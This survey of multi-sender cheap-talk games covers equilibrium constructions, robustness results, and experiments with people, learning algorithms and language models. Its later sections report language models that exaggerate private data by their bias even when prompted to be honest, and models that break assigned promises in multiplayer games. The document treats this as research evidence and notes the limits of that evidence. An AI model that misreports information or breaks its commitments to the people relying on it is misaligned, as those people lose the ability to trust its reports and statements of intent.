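Suppose two encoders observe the same source and report at the same time to one decoder, and no player can commit to a strategy in advance. If both encoders want an action above the source, the decoder can act on the lower report. An encoder that exaggerates alone then doesn't change the action, and one that understates makes its own outcome worse. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium for biases of any size, whereas a single encoder with such a bias can only report which interval the source lies in.

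Opposite biases are harder to handle. Suppose the source is in [0,1] and the biases are 0.05 and −0.05. If the first encoder reports 0.45 and the second reports 0.40, the decoder can't tell which one is lying. It can deter both from lying by choosing the action 0.60, which leaves whichever one lied worse off than if it had told the truth. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) proves that such a response exists for every pair of reports if and only if the biases' absolute values sum to at most half the length of the source's range.

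These equilibria are fragile. To justify acting at 0.60, the decoder must believe that the source is 0.60 when the reports are 0.45 and 0.40. A decoder that could commit would not need to justify the action, and could threaten one that is bad for both encoders. Battaglini shows that no equilibrium with truthful reports survives if each encoder has a small chance of observing a random value instead of the source. With like biases, for example, a decoder that allows for mistakes would no longer trust the lower report completely, so the encoders would start to gain by exaggerating. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, requires robustness to a broad class of beliefs about such noise and finds that only interval equilibria remain, however large the range of the source. The decoder does best by consulting encoders with small, opposite biases.

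The rule of acting on the lower report is also open to collusion. If the source is 0.40 and the biases are 0.05 and 0.08, both encoders do better if they both report 0.45 than if they both report 0.40. Once they agree to this, neither gains by changing its own report.

The timing of the reports also matters. Sarıtaş and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that if the encoders each report once, in turn, every equilibrium again divides the source into intervals.

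### Battaglini's construction

When the source has two dimensions, full disclosure no longer requires implausible beliefs. In the simplest case, the first encoder is biased only on the first component and the second encoder only on the second. The decoder takes each component from the encoder that agrees with it on that component, so neither encoder has a reason to lie.

The general construction works for any two biases b₁ and b₂ that do not lie along the same line:

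1. The first encoder reports the number b₂·U, and the second reports b₁·U. Here b·U is the sum of the products of the matching components, so it measures how far the source lies in the direction of b.
2. The decoder solves these two equations for U and acts at the solution. There is exactly one solution because the biases point along different lines.
3. If the second encoder is honest, the first can change the action V only in ways that keep b₁·V equal to b₁·U. The error V − U is then perpendicular to b₁.
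4. By Pythagoras's theorem, the first encoder's cost is ‖V − U − b₁‖² = ‖V − U‖² + ‖b₁‖². This is smallest when V = U, so the first encoder reports honestly. The same argument applies to the second.

For example, let b₁ = (1, 0), b₂ = (1, 1) and U = (2, 3). The first encoder reports 5 and the second reports 2, so the decoder acts at (2, 3). The first encoder's ideal action is (3, 3), but reporting 6 would move the action to (2, 4) and raise that encoder's cost from 1 to 2.

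The argument does not depend on the size of the biases, and Battaglini (2002), the published version, concludes that full disclosure is generically possible however large the conflict of interest. With a two-dimensional source, a single encoder can reveal everything except the component along its bias, but only for certain distributions. *Communicating About Endogenous Issues* (2026) cites work by Levy and Razin in which spillovers between issues obstruct such disclosure by a single encoder. A second encoder supplies the missing component and makes the result independent of the distribution.

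The encoders don't need to know how large each other's biases are, but all three players must know the directions of the biases, which is demanding for devices with different owners. The construction can also work when the encoders report in turn, if the directions in which their utilities rise fastest meet an extra condition.

### Collusion, noise and bounded sources

Both encoders would gain from a binding agreement to lie. With biases (1, 0) and (0, 1), each has a cost of 1 under honest reporting. If each overstates the component it reports by 0.5, the action moves by (0.5, 0.5) and both costs fall to 0.5. But each encoder's lie lowers only the other's cost and raises its own by 0.25, so each would break the agreement if it could. Battaglini proves that, with quadratic costs, honest reporting is the only equilibrium between the two encoders once the decoder follows this rule, so talking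 beforehand doesn't help them. Two sensors with the same owner could still collude, because the owner can program both.

Small observation errors do less harm here than in one dimension, because any two numbers correspond to some source value and the decoder never faces contradictory reports. Battaglini's conclusion that the equilibrium survives rare errors unchanged is slightly too strong, since a decoder that allows for errors would usually move its estimate a little away from the reported point. Battaglini analyses noisy observations for a source spread evenly over the whole plane in a later paper, according to *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008).

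A bounded source is harder to handle because some pairs of reports become impossible. Suppose the source lies in a disc of radius 1, its value is (0.6, 0.8), and the first encoder's bias is (−0.3, 0). If that encoder reports 0.9 for the second component, the combined reports give (0.6, 0.9), which is outside the disc. A decoder that chooses the nearest point in the disc moves to about (0.55, 0.83). This lowers the encoder's cost from 0.09 to 0.066, so it has an incentive to misreport.

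The decoder can try to respond to impossible reports with an action that neither encoder likes. Ambrus and Takahashi work out when such a response exists, again without commitment:

- **A disc of radius 1.** Full disclosure is possible if the biases point in the same direction or if neither is longer than 1. Otherwise it is impossible.
- **A square with sides of length 1.** Full disclosure is possible for biases of any size if the encoders never want to move the same component in opposite directions. If they do, and one encoder's bias exceeds 1/2 in both components, it is impossible.

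When biases are very large, the decoder needs a single point that is the worst possible action for both encoders. A corner of a square can be such a point, but a disc has none unless the biases have the same direction. In one of Ambrus and Takahashi's examples, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. One adviser favours education and the other the military. If their reports add up to more than the budget, the policymaker can give everything to healthcare, which both advisers like least.

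That response is severe, however, if the advisers have made only a small mistake. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also look for equilibria in which nearly correct observations lead to nearly correct actions. For a two-dimensional source with a smooth boundary, such as a disc, no such equilibrium gives full disclosure, however small the biases are, unless they point in exactly the same direction. Under mild conditions, some information still gets through even when the biases are very large, as long as they aren't exactly opposed.

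*Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019) studies a decoder that has a restricted set of actions and doesn't know the encoders' biases exactly. It shows that if full disclosure is possible in any equilibrium, it is also possible in one that is robust to uncertainty about the biases.

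## What learning agents and language models do in these games

The equilibria described so far assume that both players compute their best responses without error. Experimenters have tested how people, learning algorithms and language models actually behave, mostly in games where neither player can commit to a strategy. In the equilibria of these games, an encoder with a fixed bias reports only which interval the source lies in.

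### People reveal more than equilibrium allows

Cai and Wang tested this prediction in a laboratory (*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, 2006). The working-paper version (*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, 2003) describes the design. The source is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 with equal probability. The encoder sees it and sends any set of these numbers, so it can choose how vague to be. The decoder then picks an action from 1 to 9. For source s and action a, the decoder gets 110 − 10|s − a|^1.4 points and the encoder gets 110 − 10|s + d − a|^1.4, where d is the bias.

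| Bias d | Most informative equilibrium | Correlation of source and action | Encoder's points | Decoder's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Every value separate | 1 | 106.2 | 110.0 |
| 1.2 | {1, 3} and {5, 7, 9} | 0.866 | 89.5 | 95.4 |
| 2 | {1} and {3, 5, 7, 9} | 0.707 | 72.4 | 87.4 |
| 4 | Babbling | 0 | 29.5 | 71.6 |

Full disclosure is possible at d = 0.5 because neighbouring source values are 2 apart, which is more than twice the bias.

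As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the bias grew, and average payoffs were close to the equilibrium values. But encoders revealed more than equilibrium allows, and decoders relied more on the messages. At d = 4, messages carry no information in equilibrium. When encoders sent "5", however, the source was 1 in 44% of cases, 3 in 16%, 5 in 29%, 7 in 6% and 9 in 5%. The message lowered the entropy of the source from 2.32 bits to 1.93. A decoder that knew these frequencies would choose 3 and expect about 80 points, rather than the 70 from choosing 5.

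Cai and Wang explain the pattern by how many steps ahead each person thinks. Some encoders tell the truth. Others expect the decoder to believe them, so they report their own favourite action, s + d. At d = 4, a truthful encoder who sees 5 and an exaggerating one who sees 1 both send "5". Some decoders expect the exaggeration and subtract d. If everyone kept reasoning this way, the messages would lose their meaning, but most people stop after a step or two. About 75% of the participants fitted one of these types. One session lasted 31 rounds, and play did not clearly move towards equilibrium.

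Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants. *Numeric vs Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* reports that in 25 years of such experiments, people have rarely divided the source into intervals and have generally added some amount to the true value instead.

### Algorithms that learn from rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent tries different choices and shifts towards those that have earned higher rewards. In early work with neural networks, conflicting goals made communication hard to learn. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that self-interested senders give receivers a reason to stop listening. In a negotiation game it describes, agents learned to use a language channel when each agent's reward was the pair's combined reward.

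Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues reported a more positive result in 2021. According to Condorelli and Furlan's *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (2023), Noukhovitch's team trained neural networks on a version of Crawford and Sobel's game in which the source lies on a circle, and the networks communicated even when the encoder was biased. This result is hard to compare with equilibrium because, with a uniform source and quadratic costs, each interval would have to be longer than the one before it all the way around the circle, which is impossible.

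Condorelli and Furlan therefore returned to a line. Their source is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 with equal probability, costs are quadratic, and the encoder has six messages. The decoder has eleven actions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Neither algorithm knows the payoff functions. Each keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of its reward from choosing a after observing s, where s is the source for the encoder and the message for the decoder. After each round, it moves the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward r that it received:

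Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + 0.1 [r − Q(s,a)]

The algorithm picks each a with probability proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/τ). The temperature τ starts at 0.1 and falls towards zero, so the algorithm tries a wide range of choices at first and later almost always picks the one with the highest Q(s,a).

All 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5 settled, typically within a million rounds, and most reached a Nash equilibrium. At the few biases where play did not reach equilibrium, the average gain from switching to a best response was at most about 0.00085.

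The indifference conditions for intervals give the best equilibrium at each bias:

| Bias b | Source values in each group, lowest group first | Bits conveyed, out of 2.58 | Decoder's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.58 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.46 | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 2, 4 | 0.92 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1, 5 | 0.65 | 0.067 |
| Above 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 0.117 |

At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the algorithms reached either the best equilibrium or the second best. At smaller biases they ended further from the best one. Full disclosure is an equilibrium up to b = 0.1, but they reached it only when the bias was almost zero. At b = 0.05 they had already settled on groups of one, two and three values. Lowering the temperature more slowly brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

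As the bias b grows, an encoder at the edge of a group can become nearly indifferent between two actions, and a little random experimentation by either player can then upset the equilibrium. With groups of one, two and three values, for example, an encoder that sees 0 chooses between actions of 0 and 0.3, and becomes indifferent as b approaches 0.15. Condorelli and Furlan suggest that play drops to a less informative equilibrium when the encoder is nearly indifferent between the two equilibria. That can't be true of its average payoff, because the encoder's expected cost in every equilibrium is the decoder's plus b², so the gap between two equilibria doesn't shrink as the bias grows.

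Condorelli and Furlan also compare their algorithms' slight under-communication with laboratory results, citing Cai and Wang, who found over-communication. When low source values were more likely than high ones, the decoder received less than its babbling payoff. This cannot happen in equilibrium, because the decoder can always ignore the signal. They say they have no convincing explanation.

The outcome is quite different if only the encoder learns. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) pair a similar learning encoder with a decoder that knows the encoder's current code and best-responds to it every round. With 21 source values and no bias, the encoder always achieved at least 98% of the possible gain from communication, even when it started by babbling. They also prove that, with a bias above 0.025, the encoder never settles on an equilibrium if it keeps experimenting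 at a low enough rate.

In simulations with b = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the encoder pools the highest source values and keeps changing its messages for the rest. At each low value, it learns to use the message of a higher one, because a higher action gives it a better reward. It then stops using that message at the higher value to avoid pooling it with the lower one. Eventually the encoder sends some message only when experimenting at random, so the decoder learns almost nothing from it and acts near the middle of the range. That makes the message attractive at middle source values, and the cycle continues.

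Both players nevertheless do better on average than in the best equilibrium. The decoder can follow the changing language only because it always knows the current code. Calvano and colleagues show that the results also hold when the decoder learns faster than the encoder, but they expect less informative outcomes when the decoder learns more slowly. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, both players use the same learning rule and eventually stop experimenting. Either difference could explain why those algorithms settle and this one doesn't.

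### Language models that report private data

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in the encoder's role. The source is uniform on [0,1], and costs are quadratic, as in the standard example. Each prompt contains the source value, the bias, the payoff rules and an instruction to write one short message. The decoder is a statistical program that learns from logged pairs of messages and source values what each message implies about the source.

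The researchers fixed the design before collecting data and ran the experiment on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They used 200 source values for each combination of model, bias and prompt, and made 39,569 calls in total. The averages below leave out Llama because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format. Information is expressed as a share of the source's entropy, with the source divided into 20 equal bins.

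| Bias b | Intervals in the best equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full disclosure | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models conveyed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium. At b = 0.12, the encoder's median loss of 0.0163 implies that the decoder's mean squared error was about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in equilibrium.

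The messages were informative but not honest in the ordinary sense, because the models mostly reported the source plus their bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A decoder that knows about a constant exaggeration can subtract it and recover the source. A model that always exaggerated by exactly b would score close to 1 in the table. The scores at larger biases are lower, so some of those messages must have followed another rule.

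### Why the models reveal so much

Safety training might make models reluctant to withhold information, but this experiment can't confirm it. The researchers tested every model with a neutral prompt, one that told it to maximise its own payoff and one that stressed honesty. Stressing honesty instead of payoff made a negligible difference to informativeness. The 99.5% figure combines results from all three prompts, so models added the bias even when the prompt stressed honesty.

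The payoffs also gave the models little reason to be vague. Because the decoder adapts to the whole set of messages, the game resembles the one in which the encoder commits first, where full disclosure is the best code for an encoder with a fixed bias. At b = 0.04, the encoder loses 0.0016 per message under full disclosure and 0.0148 in the four-interval equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues make this point and conclude that their results don't show what models would do where vagueness benefits the encoder. The firm's game would be a better test, since a firm that commits first gains by passing some bad projects.

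The models weren't best-responding to the decoder either. Once the decoder has learned to subtract 0.04, a single message that adds 0.08 gives the encoder the action it wants. Adding only 0.04 makes sense for an encoder that expects the decoder to take its message literally, like the exaggerators in Cai and Wang's experiment. The prompt didn't explain how the decoder would interpret messages, so the models had no particular reason to expect otherwise.

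No model adopted the textbook equilibrium without help, so recognising a textbook game doesn't seem to explain the basic result. Recognition may explain how the models responded to a hint, though. The researchers told them how many intervals the best equilibrium has and checked whether each message named a correct interval containing the source. Gemini 3.5 Flash did this in 84% to 99% of messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four models without reasoning almost never did it.

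The boundary formula is standard and probably appears in the models' training data, so the models could have recalled it. To test this, the researchers gave a false hint with two intervals too many, a number that no equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and named a correct interval in 9% to 35% of messages, which suggests that it sometimes checked the number. The other models did so in at most 2% of messages. With the correct hint, models usually became vaguer, and their losses rose in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

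The study also shows that the score can depend heavily on the decoder. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 responded to the hint with the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages. The original decoder read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and a range such as "0.51 to 0.74" as 0.51, and put both on one scale. The messages scored 0.170 with this decoder and 0.540 after the researchers corrected it, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529. The researchers found the error by checking the raw text, because the statistical procedure did not reveal it.

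### Messages about what a model will do

An encoder reports a source value that the decoder can't see. In games where all agents know the payoffs and none has private data, they can also exchange messages about what they intend to do. Such a message can help two players coordinate, but it is credible only if the sender would want to carry out the stated action once the other player believes the message.

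*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied pairs of small language models that played the same game for ten rounds. The models were Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In half of the pairs, the models exchanged one-sentence messages before choosing action A or B in each round. The study covered 19,200 pairs, spread evenly over four games and six ways of describing them. It measured how often a model changed its action from one round to the next.

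| Game | Payoff if both play A | Payoff if both play B | Payoff to B against A | Payoff to A against B | Fall in switching with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 45.8 points |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 51.6 points |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 38.7 points |
| Harmony | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 43.5 points |

Overall, models switched in 63.8% of rounds without messages and 18.9% of rounds with them. Messages also raised the rate at which both models played A by 26 to 30 percentage points, and the average payoff by 0.4 to 1.0 per round.

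Equilibrium theory doesn't explain the pattern well. In a single round of the stag hunt, both players choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, so messages can help them settle on the better one. Yet messages reduced switching least in that game. In the harmony game, A is better whatever the partner does, so messages should make no difference, but they reduced switching by 43.5 points.

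Much of the effect came from messages correcting some models' strange habit of switching actions almost every round. Without messages, Qwen and Granite switched in more than 90% of rounds. In the harmony game, both models alternated throughout in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs, and most of these pairs alternated in step. Two models that alternate in step get 5 and 0 in turn, averaging 2.5, when they could get 5 every round. Gemma and Falcon alternated much less without messages, and messages reduced their switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 points. Larger models may not have this habit, so the averages are weak evidence of how much messages would help them.

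The models did respond to what they read. In replays of earlier games, Lorè and colleagues varied the partner's last action and whether its message stressed mutual benefit or self-interest. The effect of the message depended on the last action. This is some evidence about models as decoders, but the models only had to react to stated intentions. A direct test would be to give a model reports from an encoder with a known bias of 0.05 and check whether it subtracts the 0.05. The next step would be to describe an interval code to the model and check whether it acts at the middle of the interval.

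### Broken promises

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models keep public promises. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-shot games with three to five players. In a prompt, they told the model what it and the other players had promised to do, then asked it to choose its actual action. Each model faced about 750 such situations five times, and its most common answer to each counted as its decision.

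On average, the models broke 56.6% of their promises. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and hardly changed with the number of players.

The payoffs provide a benchmark for these figures. In the public goods game, each player has 5 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies the total by 1.5 and divides it equally, so with three players, each contributed token returns half a token to the player who gave it. A player who cares only about its own payoff therefore contributes nothing and breaks five of the six possible promises, all except a promise of zero.

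In the weakest-link game, a player's payoff is 3 times the lowest effort in the group minus 2 times its own effort. Its best response is to match the lowest effort among the others. If it has promised an effort of 5 and another player has promised 2, keeping its promise gives it a payoff of −4. Lowering its effort to 2 gives it a payoff of 2 and doesn't change the others' payoffs. Shi and colleagues count this as a broken promise, although it is hardly deception.

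The table compares three models with a player that maximises its own payoff and believes the others' promises. The fishery value is a range because that player is indifferent in some situations.

| Game with three players | Payoff-maximiser breaks | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma: someone must bear a cost, or those who refused all lose heavily | 50% | 50% | 50% | 17% |
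| Diner's dilemma: the group splits the bill equally | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| El Farol bar: pleasant only if fewer than half go | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared fishery: collapses if the total catch is too high | 68–86% | 83% | 52% | 42% |
| Public goods | 83% | 83% | 42% | 0% |
| Weakest link | 83% | 83% | 50% | 3% |

GPT-5-mini's rates match the benchmark in every game. Across all games and group sizes, the payoff-maximiser would break between 63% and 68% of its promises, so the models on average kept somewhat more promises than it would. Breaking a promise wasn't always in the model's interest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke every promise in the three-player bar game, including those it would have gained by keeping if the others had kept theirs.

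Harm to the group also seemed to make the models less likely to break promises. They broke promises in 72.9% of cases where doing so would benefit the model without harming the group, and in 38.4% of cases where it would benefit the model at the group's expense.

The results are limited evidence about deception for two reasons. The researchers assigned the promises, so the models never decided to make them. The prompts also gave each model the goal of maximising its payout, so a model that broke a promise for profit was following its instructions. Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own too, but they leave testing this to later work.

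GPT-5.1 rated 20,428 explanations for broken promises. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. This is weak evidence that the models hadn't noticed, because the prompt asked only for an action and brief reasoning.

Even so, the results matter for games in which the encoder commits first, because a language model that says it will follow a code isn't bound to do so.
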